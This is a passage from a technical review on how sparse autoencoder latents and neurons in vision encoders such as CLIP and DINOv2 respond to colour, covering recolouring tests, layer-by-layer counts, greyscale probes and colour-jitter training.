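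Comparing only two colours gives a coarse picture of how a feature responds to hue. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) changes the hue of rendered objects in small steps and records how the features of several vision networks change. It measures the networks' own features, not SAE latents. The same method would show whether a latent for red lights first activates at yellow, at orange or only at red.

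*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) ran ImageNet images and blurred or noisy copies of them through a vision transformer and an SAE, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. The similarities for blurred patches had nearly the same distribution in an ordinary transformer as in one fine-tuned on blurred images. Replacing the blur with a hue rotation would make this a colour test that could be run on many photographs, but the method has two drawbacks. First, cosine similarity, like Jaccard overlap, does not show which latents changed. Second, the study trained its SAEs on a mix of clean and corrupted images. Including recoloured images in the training data would help an SAE reconstruct them, but it might also fill part of the dictionary with latents for unnaturally coloured objects, such as crimson grass.

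### Two strawberry latents in DINOv3

In the essay *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Preston Jensen trains an SAE on class tokens from the small version of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. This model turns each image into 384 numbers, and the SAE has 12,288 latents, of which at most 32 are active for any image. A companion page, the *Feature Atlas*, shows every latent as a tile linked to its nearest neighbours.

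Jensen draws a latent by adjusting the pixels of an image until its DINOv3 vector points as closely as possible in the latent's decoder direction. The colours of these pictures are unreliable, because when Jensen applied the method to the vectors of real photographs, the results had more saturation and contrast than the originals. The decoder direction also does not determine what activates the latent. A vivid red strawberry in one of these pictures is therefore weak evidence that the latent requires red to activate.

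An earlier draft of *Playing with Vision Embeddings* names 32 of the latents, all after things such as a pomegranate, a golf ball or a monarch butterfly. Two are named "broccoli" and "cauliflower". These vegetables have similar shapes but different colours, so at least one of the two latents may depend on colour. Recolouring a cauliflower green in an image would be a good test of this.

Jensen does not recolour anything, but tests two latents in a way that would carry over to colour. Latents 1511 and 2314 both looked like strawberries. To bring out the difference, Jensen removed from each direction the part it shares with the other, which for directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1 leaves

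d₁ − (d₁ · d₂) d₂,

and drew what remained. The pictures suggested one whole strawberry for 1511 and many strawberries, some cut open, for 2314. That left open whether size, number or wholeness made the difference, so Jensen varied them in turn. As a single strawberry shrank from 224 pixels, 1511 weakened and 2314 strengthened, until the strawberry was about 30 pixels across and 2314 began to weaken too. With the size fixed at 125 pixels, adding more strawberries also lowered 1511 and raised 2314. The last comparison was between a large whole strawberry and a large sliced one:

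| Latent | Whole | Sliced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1511 | 0.511 | 0.067 | −87% |
| 2314 | 0.218 | 0.160 | −27% |

Jensen concludes that latent 1511 responds specifically to single, large, whole strawberries. The tests of number and size support "single" and "large" well. "Whole" is less certain, because slicing a strawberry exposes pale flesh and removes much of the seeded skin, changing colour and texture as well as shape. If painting a whole strawberry pale pink also lowered the latent's activation to 0.07, the latent would depend on colour, and the result for the sliced strawberry would not be evidence that it needs a whole one.

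With a threshold of zero, a retention rate would count both latents as surviving the slicing, even 1511.

Another of Jensen's experiments suggests that the decoder directions of some object latents include the object's usual colour. Jensen blended the directions for corn kernels and screws in different proportions and generated a picture for each blend. At 70 per cent corn, the kernels had a silver sheen. At 30 per cent corn, ordinary screws lay next to orange, corn-like ones. But a latent that adds orange to the reconstruction could still fire on grey corn, and testing this would require a recoloured photograph of corn.

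### Crashes in photographs and cartoons

Stevens and colleagues report latents that respond to a subject across visual styles. They explored the latents by hand, using SAEs that take activations from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP and DINOv2. In their search tool, a researcher marks patches in a picture, such as the crumpled bonnet of a car. The tool sums each latent's activation over those patches, picks the latents with the highest totals and displays the images that activate them most.

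CLIP latent 20,652 fired on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general. The closest latent in the DINOv2 dictionary, 9,762, did not fire reliably on the same pictures, and its top ImageNet images did not match the idea of a crash. Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP has an abstract representation of accidents that DINOv2 lacks. They suggest language is the reason, since captions can group a news photograph and a cartoon that look nothing alike.

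This finding shows that the CLIP dictionary contains a latent that fires across styles, but it is weaker evidence that DINOv2 SAEs lack one. It covers only one DINOv2 dictionary, and another SAE on the same encoder might have such a latent, since dictionaries differ a good deal from one training run to the next. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images, so captions are not the only difference between them.

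The effect of colour is hard to isolate because the cartoon differs from the photograph in its outlines, shading, texture and level of detail, and shows a different crash. If the crash latent fires on both a photograph of a silver car and a drawing of a red one, it does so despite the change of colour and all the other differences. If both cars are silver, we learn little about colour. When a latent does not fire on the cartoon, as happened with the one from DINOv2, colour is only one of many possible causes. Tests across styles can therefore support a claim that a latent is colour-invariant, but they can hardly show that it is colour-dependent.

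Style transfer redraws one image with the texture of another. It keeps the layout fixed but can change more than texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises a widely used set of such images, one of which has the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair. The borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of local shape, such as contours. If a latent's activation changes on the restyled boat, the cause could be the chair's colour, its texture or a recognisable part of the chair.

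The images used to train the SAE may also matter. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained SAEs on captioned web images and DomainNet, which shows the same object categories in photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles. Stevens and colleagues used ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so their SAEs were probably less likely to learn separate latents for style.

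Their CLIP dictionary also contains latents that seem to depend on colour, which they label "blue feathers", "yellow feathers" and "red feathers". When they lowered the "blue feathers" latent for a picture of a blue jay, a bird classifier changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This shows that the latent affects the classification, but not what activates it. Its activations on a blue car and on a blue jay recoloured red would show whether it needs blue, feathers or both. If the recoloured jay also activated "red feathers", the two latents would be a real example of hue equivariance.

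### Where a latent fires and what drives it

A recolouring test works only if the edit changes the pixels that the latent depends on, and for some latents these are far from the patch where the activation appears. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports this effect using SAEs on every layer of a large CLIP model. One latent, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but it was driven by a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture and fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Self-attention makes this possible by carrying information from the pills and the face to the floor's token.

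Han and colleagues give every patch p of an image I a score A(p | z_k, I) for its contribution to the activation of latent k. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, starts from the latent's activation and works backwards through the SAE and the transformer, dividing the activation among the inputs at each step. They checked the scores by starting from a blank image and inserting the original patches one by one, highest score first. The latent's activation recovered much faster than when they inserted the patches in order of how active the latent had been at each one. AttnLRP also did better than three other scoring methods.

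Displaced activations can cause two errors in a colour test. If a latent depends on the car but fires on the road beside it, a researcher who repaints the car and checks only the car's patches will miss any change. If a latent fires on the car but depends on the road, it will stay active when the car is repainted and be mistaken for a colour-invariant car latent. Scoring the patches before the edit would catch both errors.

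Patch scores can't replace the recolouring, because a red bonnet gets a high score whether the latent depends on its shape or its redness. The insertion check also has a weakness, because a few patches on a blank background differ from the encoder's training images at least as much as a hue-rotated photograph does.

To see how often this happens, Han and colleagues also reviewed the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and marked those whose strongest patches did not match their causes. Before layer 9, such latents were rare and all fired only at the class token. They became more common in later layers, peaking at about 14 per cent in layer 22. Examples included latents for "knight in armour" and for "three". If 14 per cent is typical of late layers, someone who checked only the patches where latents fire would misjudge the cause of about one in seven latents there.

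Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, likewise argue that top images and highlighted regions are a poor guide to what a latent represents, especially when categories are closely related. They raise or lower the latent in the patch vectors and decode the result into an image. The visible change indicates what the latent contributes. Like Jensen's pictures, these images are evidence about a latent's output, and a recolouring test would still be needed to establish what activates it.

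### What a few chosen latents say about frequency

The crash latent shows that at least one latent in the CLIP dictionary isn't tied to a single visual style. Stevens and colleagues didn't pick it at random, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how many other latents are like it.

How researchers search for latents affects which ones they find. Looking for a latent that fires on crashes in several styles favours latents that ignore style, while starting from a jay's blue feathers favours latents that respond to blue. Both searches succeeded in the same dictionary of 24,576 latents, and would have done so whether 5 or 50 per cent of those latents depended on colour. Jensen's two strawberry latents, out of 12,288, came from browsing for similar pictures. The traffic-light experiment selects even more directly, since it displays the latents that changed most.

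The 14 per cent from Han and colleagues is better evidence of frequency, because they reviewed the first 100 latents instead of choosing striking ones. Even if those 100 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 8 to 22 per cent. The 100 may also be unrepresentative, because the study used Matryoshka SAEs. These usually train the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, so the first latents tend to represent broader concepts than later ones.

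There is also no obvious way to avoid editing images. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard interpretability measures for vision SAEs, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and how similar a latent's activating images are. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a latent's label predicts its activations. A good result on one of them is therefore a poor reason to assume anything about how untested latents respond to colour.

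A random sample would not have to be large. The margin of error on the share of colour-invariant latents is at most about 5 percentage points with a sample of 400 and at most about 10 with a sample of 100. The sample should exclude latents that fire on too few test images to score, and the researcher should report how many were excluded. Stevens and colleagues have published their code and models, so someone could run this test on their CLIP dictionary without training anything new.

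## How many dictionary features are about colour, layer by layer

Several groups have labelled large samples of latents by what they appear to respond to. The labelling involved no recolouring, but it gives a rough idea of how many latents are about colour and at what depth.

### Labelling 6,600 latents by hand

The largest count comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images. They annotated 200 latents per layer, about 6,600 in total, which implies eleven layers per model.

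Latents in early layers often fire on only a few patches of an image, sometimes on a single one, so the whole image says little about them. The annotators therefore also looked at the patches that activated each latent most. For late layers, it helped more to know the class labels of the images. They then sorted the latents into eleven categories:

| Category | What the top patches or images have in common |
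|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle |
| Colour | A consistent colour, an abrupt change of colour, or something else to do with colour |
| Texture | A repeating pattern |
| Semantic | A high-level concept, even one that is hard to name in a word |
| Object | A concrete thing or part, such as sky, a dog or a dog's nose |
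| Background | Everything except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever the content |
| Miscellaneous | A clear visual similarity that fits no other category |
| Polysemantic | Several unrelated groups of patches or images |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing recognisable |

No category covers objects of a particular colour, so under the definitions a latent for red cars could count as either "colour" or "object".

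The researchers cross-checked the labels repeatedly but acknowledge that labelling is subjective and that they may have missed subtle concepts. In a blind test, they also rated a random mix of 640 latents and ordinary neurons per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same kind of rating. Both groups found latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer. This supports using SAEs, but it doesn't show that two people would agree on which latents are about colour. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, so the category counts there are probably less reliable.

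### Colour early, objects late

In all three models, low-level categories such as colour and line are prominent in the early layers, and objects become more common later. The paper charts the proportions but doesn't state percentages for colour, so its text gives the general trend but not a figure for each layer. If the 200 latents from a layer are a random sample, the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points, and about 4 points for a category that makes up 10 per cent of the latents. A drop from 30 to 5 per cent would be clear in a sample of this size, but a difference between 5 and 8 per cent in neighbouring layers could be chance.

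The share of colour latents is hard to compare across layers because the dictionaries differ in size. The researchers chose an SAE for each layer that left less than 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and deeper layers generally needed more latents or more active ones to achieve this. If a larger dictionary has twenty latents for dog breeds where a smaller one has a single latent for dogs, its share of colour latents will be lower even if it has all the same colour latents.

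The same feature can also be counted in several layers. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction for green can pass through many layers with little change. The researchers traced this in a circuit, a small set of latents that together explain one of the model's predictions. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the latent in the later layer whose direction was most similar to one in the earlier layer was always part of the circuit. The 6,600 latents therefore probably represent far fewer distinct features.

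A feature's depth can also change during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) used class tokens to track SAE latents across layers and training checkpoints. Early in training, the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often shifted, more often to an earlier layer than a deeper one. These shifts became rarer as training went on.

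Finally, each latent counts once, however often it fires. The annotation study found that many middle layers have one group of latents that fires often and another that fires rarely. If 10 of 200 latents are for colour and each fires on half of all images, while the other 190 each fire on 1 per cent, an average image activates 5 colour latents and 1.9 others. The colour latents are then 5 per cent of the total but produce 72 per cent of the activations.

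### Colour latents near the end of CLIP

A second CLIP model shows the same progression from colours to objects. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting which visual concepts a vision-language model picks up from an image. The team trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on six of the 24 layers of the large version of CLIP. Early layers had latents for colours and simple textures, middle layers for objects and the deepest layers for whole scenes. The paper gives examples but does not count the latents of each kind.

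Late layers still have colour latents, however. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE called PatchSAE on layer 11 of 12 in the Base version of CLIP. Its 49,152 latents include one for yellow, one for yellow flowers and one for dogs with black, white and brown fur. The paper doesn't report how many others involve colour, but if 1 per cent of the dictionary did, that would be about 492 latents. The "blue feathers" latent that Stevens and colleagues found also came from layer 11 of CLIP.

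PatchSAE comes with a statistic that could help to find colour latents without labelling them by hand. For each latent, Lim and colleagues take the images that activate it most and work out p_c, the share of the total activation that comes from images of class c. The label entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

The entropy is zero if all the images belong to one class, and about 2.3 (with natural logarithms) if the activation is spread evenly over ten classes. A latent for yellow should have high entropy, because lemons, taxis and school buses all activate it, but so should a latent for round things or for pencil drawings. Low entropy also doesn't distinguish a latent for strawberries of any colour from one for red strawberries, since nearly all photographs of strawberries show red ones.

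One of their examples comes closer to a test of invariance. They compared two pictures of hens that differed in style or background. A "hen" latent fired on the bird in both pictures, while latents such as "yellow" and "net" fired on only one. But colour was at most one of several differences between the pictures, as with the crash latent in photographs and cartoons.

### Counting neurons instead of latents

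The most detailed figures on colour are for transformers' own neurons. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled 768 neurons in each of the twelve layers of four models: CLIP, DINOv2, a transformer trained on labelled images, and a masked autoencoder, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

The labels came from an automatic method, CLIP-Dissect. It uses CLIP to turn 113,305 images and 20,000 common English words into vectors, and scores how well word j fits image i by the inner product of their vectors:

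P_ij = i_i · t_j.

For each neuron, the method then finds the word that best fits the images that most activate that neuron, correcting for words that fit many images. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose match was better than their layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 per layer. Their percentages therefore describe about two-fifths of the neurons.

The remaining labels used 1,450 different words, 45 of them colours. In all four models, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Many neurons in the early layers shared a label. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the model trained on labelled images were labelled "green", which is about 6 per cent of that layer's labelled neurons if it had the average number of them. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed much the same trend from colours to textures to objects.

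The colour share also depends on the model's task. The researchers trained three of the transformers further, once to recognise 200 bird species and once to recognise eight types of blood cell. Colour neurons became more common in both cases, presumably because colour helps distinguish one species or cell type from another. A count from a general-purpose encoder may therefore not apply to a specialised one.

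The labels are coarse. Each is a single word, so no neuron can be labelled "red car". Each word also belongs to only one category, so "orange" counts as a colour even if the neuron fires on the fruit. CLIP-Dissect matches words to whole images, which suits late layers better than early ones. A neuron that detects a corner in one patch could be labelled "green" if its top images happen to be mostly green.

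Counting neurons also misses colour when a neuron responds to several things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes a neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise, in an early layer of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network. Gorton's SAE split it into latents for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and striped patterns. A count of labelled neurons would probably miss the colour contrasts that a count of latents would include. Finding almost no colour neurons in a last layer is therefore only weak evidence that an SAE would find no colour latents there. Neither count measures how much colour information the layer's vectors contain.

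### One branch of InceptionV1

InceptionV1's later layers process the image in parallel branches, so colour can also be located by branch. The filters in one branch cover a single position of the layer's grid at a time, while those in others cover 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained SAEs on five such layers and measured how much of each latent's direction lay on a given branch's neurons.

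In the fourth of these layers, mixed4d, colour latents lay largely on a 1 by 1 branch, while latents for animal parts had about 40 to 60 per cent of their direction on the 5 by 5 branch. This is plausibly because detecting a colour, unlike detecting a leg or a snout, requires no comparison between neighbouring positions. Mixed4d is well past the first layers, so this is further evidence that some colour latents still occur deep in the network.

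Bozoukov presents examples of colour latents, not a full catalogue, so the result shows where some of them are but not how many there are. The SAEs were also trained on only the ten positions in each image with the largest activation vectors. This mostly leaves out backgrounds, so latents for blue sky or green grass could be missing. Latents are also not necessarily confined to one branch. Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of an earlier layer and found many latents spread across them. Even the most concentrated latent had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights on the 5 by 5 branch.

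### What a label leaves open

A latent labelled "colour" is probably colour-selective, but the annotation study's category includes abrupt changes of colour. A latent that fires wherever two colours meet could keep firing after a hue rotation because the boundary is still there. A latent labelled "strawberry" may be either colour-invariant or conjunctive, and the label doesn't show which.

The annotation study contains a likely example of the conjunctive kind. The researchers traced how the transformer trained on labelled images recognises a Granny Smith, a green apple. Starting from the last layer, they picked the three latents that mattered most for the prediction, then the three in the layer before that contributed most to those, and so on back to the first layer. They estimated the contribution of an earlier latent u through a later latent d as

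I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u′),

where m is the model's score for the class (relative to the average over all classes) and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The two derivatives estimate how strongly a small change in u affects the score by way of d. Multiplying by u − u′ gives the approximate effect of u being more active than usual on this image.

From layer 0 to layer 5, the circuit consisted mainly of latents for green. Latents for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and latents for round fruit by layer 8. A latent in layer 9 fired only for Granny Smiths, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes it as combining colour with shape. Under the study's own definitions, this latent would most naturally count as an object, but it would probably weaken if the apple were red. This is a prediction, because the formula only approximates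 the effect of such a change and the researchers did not recolour the apple.

A latent in layer 5 of the same model responds to the foreheads of animals that look different. It too fits the definition of an object, but it probably responds to many fur colours. The object category therefore seems to include both latents that depend on colour and latents that don't.

Features in other categories may also depend on colour. In a curve-detecting circuit, colour-contrast latents in layer 0 combined to form a line detector in layer 1. If that detector needs a difference in hue, it could switch off on a greyscale copy of the image, even though it is labelled only as a line detector.

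### How the colour share can mislead

Suppose annotators label 200 latents in an early layer and 200 in a late one, and a second team then tests every latent on recoloured images. In the invented results below, a latent counts as colour-dependent if it is colour-selective or conjunctive.

| Label | Early layer: latents | Early layer: colour-dependent | Late layer: latents | Late layer: colour-dependent |
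|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 60 | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Line or shape | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Texture | 40 | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| Object or semantic | 10 | 2 | 130 | 48 |
| Other | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **65** | **200** | **62** |

The share of latents that depend on colour barely changes across layers, from 32.5 to 31 per cent, although the share labelled "colour" falls from 30 to 5 per cent. In the late layer, most of the colour-dependent latents are for objects such as ripe strawberries and fire engines, and the annotators named the object.

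The labels would be the same if only 4 of the 130 object and semantic latents depended on colour instead of 48. The late layer's total would then be 18 latents, or 9 per cent, and colour dependence really would have declined with depth. Most of the uncertainty comes from that entry in the table. Recolouring images for a random 50 of the 130 latents would distinguish the two cases, since it would estimate the entry's true share of 37 per cent to within about 13 percentage points.

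## How much colour the vision encoder itself keeps

A latent can respond to colour only if the encoder's vectors change with colour. If CLIP gave the red car and the blue car exactly the same vector, every latent would have the same activation for both, whatever the SAE had learned. A colour test should therefore measure the change in the vector as well as the change in the latents.

### Comparing the vector with the latents

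Let Δx be the encoder's vector for the recoloured image minus its vector for the original. The score of latent i, before ReLU or TopK, changes by

w_i · Δx,

where w_i is the latent's row in W_enc. This change can't be larger than ‖w_i‖ ‖Δx‖, so a small Δx limits every latent at once. In a ReLU SAE, a latent with a score of 5 and weights of length 1 can't switch off if the vector moves by less than 5.

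The length of Δx is hard to interpret without a scale. One option is to divide it by the average distance between the vectors of pairs of unrelated photographs. A result of 3 per cent would mean that repainting the car hardly changed the encoder's output, while 50 per cent would mean that it changed the output a great deal.

Part of the change may also bypass the latents. If e = x − x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction error, then

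Δx = W_dec Δz + Δe.

When a dictionary represents a colour poorly, most of Δx ends up in Δe, so the latents barely change even though the encoder's vector does.

| Encoder's vector | Latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Barely moves | Barely change | The encoder has discarded most of the colour |
| Moves | A few change a lot | Colour has its own latents, or a few conjunctive ones |
| Moves | Many change a little | Colour is mixed into many latents, or the edit disturbed more than colour |
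| Moves | Barely change | The colour is in the reconstruction error |
| Barely moves | Some switch on or off | Those latents were close to the threshold, or to the TopK cut |

The encoder can keep colour information even when a change of colour barely moves the vector. For example, changing red to blue might move the vector by only 3 per cent, but always in the same direction. If little else moves the vector that way, a linear probe could read the colour almost perfectly, so it is worth training a probe for colour as well as measuring the distance.

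### Usual colours in greyscale photographs

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* reports such probes for five encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, SigLIP (trained on images and captions, like CLIP) and Swin-V2 (a transformer that merges patches into larger ones as it goes deeper). The researchers collected up to five photographs for each of 708 kinds of object. Each kind is usually one of ten colours, such as yellow for bananas.

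The colour probes were trained on four-fifths of the object classes and tested on the rest, so a probe tested on bananas had seen no bananas in training. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would be right 14 per cent of the time. On colour photographs, the probes were right about 76 to 82 per cent of the time at each encoder's best layer.

The researchers then converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out each one's brightness distribution, because a light object is more likely to be yellow or white than brown.

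| Encoder | Accuracy in greyscale | Drop from colour, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 32.8 |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 39.5 |
| CLIP | 41.5% | 34.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | 40.3% | 35.3 |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 37.1 |

The probes lost nearly half their accuracy but stayed far above 14 per cent. Brightness explains only a little of the remaining accuracy, since the same DINOv2 model reached 48.6 per cent without the brightness correction, about 5 points higher. Accuracy rose somewhat with DINOv2 model size, from 41.8 per cent for the smallest model to 48.0 per cent for the largest.

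To check that no trace of the original colour had survived the conversion, the researchers used a second dataset, Visual-CounterFact, which pairs a picture of an object in its usual colour with a recoloured version, such as a blue strawberry. After the researchers converted both to greyscale, the probes could not recover the blue, but they could predict the strawberry's usual red from either picture. The probes must therefore have relied on the kind of object shown. Because every picture was grey, the check doesn't show what happens when a visible blue conflicts with the usual red.

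The researchers also trained a second set of probes to name the object, then checked how often the colour probe gave the usual colour of the object named. If the object probe labels a grey lemon as a lime, for example, "green" counts as a match. In the later layers, the two probes matched about 55 to 65 per cent of the time for every encoder except the masked autoencoder, which scored lower. The predicted colour matched the predicted object more often than it matched the true object, which suggests that both probes draw on the same information about the object, even when that information is wrong.

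The information need not be very specific. A probe would beat 14 per cent if it had learned that furry things are often brown and leafy things are often green, even without any information about bananas in particular.

Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, two models that answer questions about images, contain copies of CLIP that changed during the models' training. Probes on those copies predicted objects much less accurately than probes on the original CLIP, and the objects' usual colours somewhat less accurately. Much of the information became readable again in later parts of each model. The results of a colour test of an SAE on the original CLIP may therefore not apply to a copy inside a larger model. PaliGemma's copy of SigLIP, however, hardly changed.

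### Why a "yellow" latent might fire on a grey banana

Suppose a latent's score is the sum of three parts: 3 if the image contains visible yellow, 2 if it shows the kind of object that is usually yellow, and a bias of −1.5. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Image | Score | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 3.5 | on |
| Yellow car | 1.5 | on |
| Grey banana | 0.5 | on |
| Grey car | −1.5 | off |

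The latent's top images would be bananas and lemons, and "yellow" would be a reasonable label. But the latent would still fire on greyscale bananas, because the object alone contributes enough to the score. SAE training is unlikely to separate the object from the colour, since bananas in ordinary photographs are nearly always yellow.

This latent responds to colour, as comparing a grey car with a yellow one would show, but someone who tested it only on greyscale bananas might call it colour-invariant. The latent for anything that is either red or a car is similar in this respect. A purple banana would be a harder test than a grey one, because visible purple might lower the score below zero.

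No one seems to have run this test on SAE latents. The greyscale results show that a probe can be trained to find the usual colour in the vectors, but they don't show whether any SAE latent responds to it.

In CLIP, a latent for yellow might also respond to the written word "yellow". In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) showed a version of CLIP the names of colours, written in letters of a different colour. They found neurons, some of them in early layers, that responded to the same colour whether it appeared in the letters, in the background or as a word. When they matched CLIP's image vectors with colour names, the best match was the colour of the letters for 17 per cent of words on a white background and the colour named by the word for 81 per cent. Test images for a colour latent should therefore contain no colour words.

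### Colour structure in eleven encoders

A probe shows whether colours can be told apart, but not how the encoder arranges them. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compares how eleven vision transformers arrange colours with human colour categories. It uses 330 standard colour samples, drawn both as flat squares and as shaded spheres. The 86 human categories are based on a survey of 2,496 people, and they overlap, so a sample can be partly red and partly dark red.

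For every pair of samples, the researchers measured the distance between the encoder's vectors and the distance between the human category memberships. The rank correlation ρ between these two sets of distances shows how similar the arrangements are. Physical colour difference could produce much of that similarity, so they also calculated a correlation that controls for it:

p = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml ρ_fl) / √((1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²)).

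Here m stands for the model, f for the human categories and l for a standard measure of colour difference.

On the spheres, the larger of two masked autoencoders reached ρ = 0.67 and p = 0.47. No encoder other than the two masked autoencoders exceeded ρ = 0.58 or p = 0.28. A masked autoencoder has to fill in missing pixels, including their colours, which is a plausible reason for the difference. However, the encoders also differ in training data, size and patch size.

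All eleven encoders had a good deal of this human-like arrangement of colours in their early layers. It weakened towards the output in CLIP, the other encoders trained with text, and DINOv2, but the masked autoencoders kept it. This fits the decline of colour-labelled neurons and latents with depth. An SAE on a late CLIP layer therefore receives vectors in which the arrangement is weaker, though the colours may still be easy to tell apart in them.

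Igali and Shamoi also trained probes to name the colour of the main object and of the background in 7,744 small photographs. Accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background in encoders trained with text, but at most about 2 points higher in the masked autoencoders. This suggests that the effect of repainting a car, compared with that of repainting the road, would be larger for CLIP's image vector than for a masked autoencoder's.

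Part of the gap may come from how the researchers obtained one vector per image. For the masked autoencoders, they averaged all the patch vectors, which gives a large background a lot of weight. For the text-trained encoders, they used each model's own image vector, which can favour the main object.

### Neurons that respond less in greyscale

Arias and colleagues counted colour-selective neurons in CLIP's convolutional image encoder by removing the colour from the 100 ImageNet patches that activated each neuron most. These neurons were slightly less common than in networks trained only to recognise objects. The number of neurons preferring each hue closely followed how common that hue is in ImageNet (a correlation of 0.965). Rare hues therefore have few neurons, so a recolouring test should include both common and rare hues.

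Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, made a similar count for DINOv2 and for transformers trained with labels. The test images were handwritten digits in ten colours. For each neuron, Bianco took the 1,000 images that activated it most and computed

α = (total activation on greyscale copies) / (total activation on colour images).

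A neuron counted as colour-selective if α was below 0.25, and as not colour-selective if α was above 0.9. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a linear probe that sorted photographs of vehicles into 15 colours.

| Network | Colour-selective neurons | Not colour-selective | Accuracy on vehicle colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained with labels | 15.5–37.3% | 20.5–32.4% | 71.9–79.0% |
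| DINOv2 | 8.9–12.1% | 39.6–56.0% | 41.6–51.8% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 1.4% | 35.0% | 54.6% |

Bianco concludes that models with a larger share of colour-selective neurons do better on colour tasks. This holds when comparing the two groups of transformers, but ResNet-18 is an exception. It has far fewer colour-selective neurons than DINOv2, yet its probe was more accurate on vehicle colours. Many neurons that each respond a little to colour can together carry as much information as a few that depend on it strongly.

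Another of Bianco's results supports this. Replacing the magnitudes of only the non-selective neurons' activations with their square roots raised DINOv2's average accuracy on vehicle colours from 45 to 59 per cent. A fixed formula can't add information about the image, so the colour information must already have been in the vectors, in a form the linear probe used poorly. An SAE might also represent such information poorly, which would make its latents look more colour-invariant than the encoder is.

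One could calculate the same ratio for SAE latents, but photographs would be better test images than digits, because a latent for car paint may never fire on a coloured "7".

### Fruit in unusual colours

An encoder's dependence on colour can also show up in its classifications. To classify an image without further training, CLIP compares the image's vector with a vector for each class name and picks the closest. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable. They paired each name with nine colours to make 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon", and searched the web for 20 images of each. After removing irrelevant results by hand, they had 6,050 images.

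CLIP's accuracy was 81.02 per cent on ordinary photographs and 51.25 per cent on the colour variants. Some of the errors followed the colour, with predictions for yellow aubergines shifting towards "lemon". Prompts that described the fruit's visual attributes raised the two figures to 85.63 and 55.09 per cent, but the gap remained about 30 percentage points.

Gare and colleagues attribute the whole drop to colour, but the variants include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured fruit, so style changes too. The drop also doesn't show that the image encoder lost the shape of the fruit. The text vector for "lemon" probably encodes some information about yellow, and a yellow aubergine could match it on colour even if the image vector represented the aubergine's shape perfectly. A latent for aubergines might stay active while the classification changed.

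*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same photographs with and without colour. Converting ImageNet's validation photographs to greyscale lowered the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network from 73.9 to 62.4 per cent, a drop of 11.5 points that comes from colour alone. This isn't directly comparable with the 30 points for fruit, because the networks and classes differ and because greyscale only removes a clue, whereas making a lemon purple adds a misleading one.

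### Training that discourages colour

Some encoders learn to ignore part of an image's colour because their training alters it. In one common method, the training program makes two copies, or views, of the same photograph and crops each differently. It may also apply colour jitter, which randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, or turn a view grey. Training then rewards the encoder f for giving the two views v₁ and v₂ similar outputs, for example by making

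‖f(v₁) − f(v₂)‖²

small, along with some safeguard against giving every image the same output. If one view shows a red car and the other shows it in grey, any part of the output that depends on red increases the loss. Shape doesn't, because both views share it.

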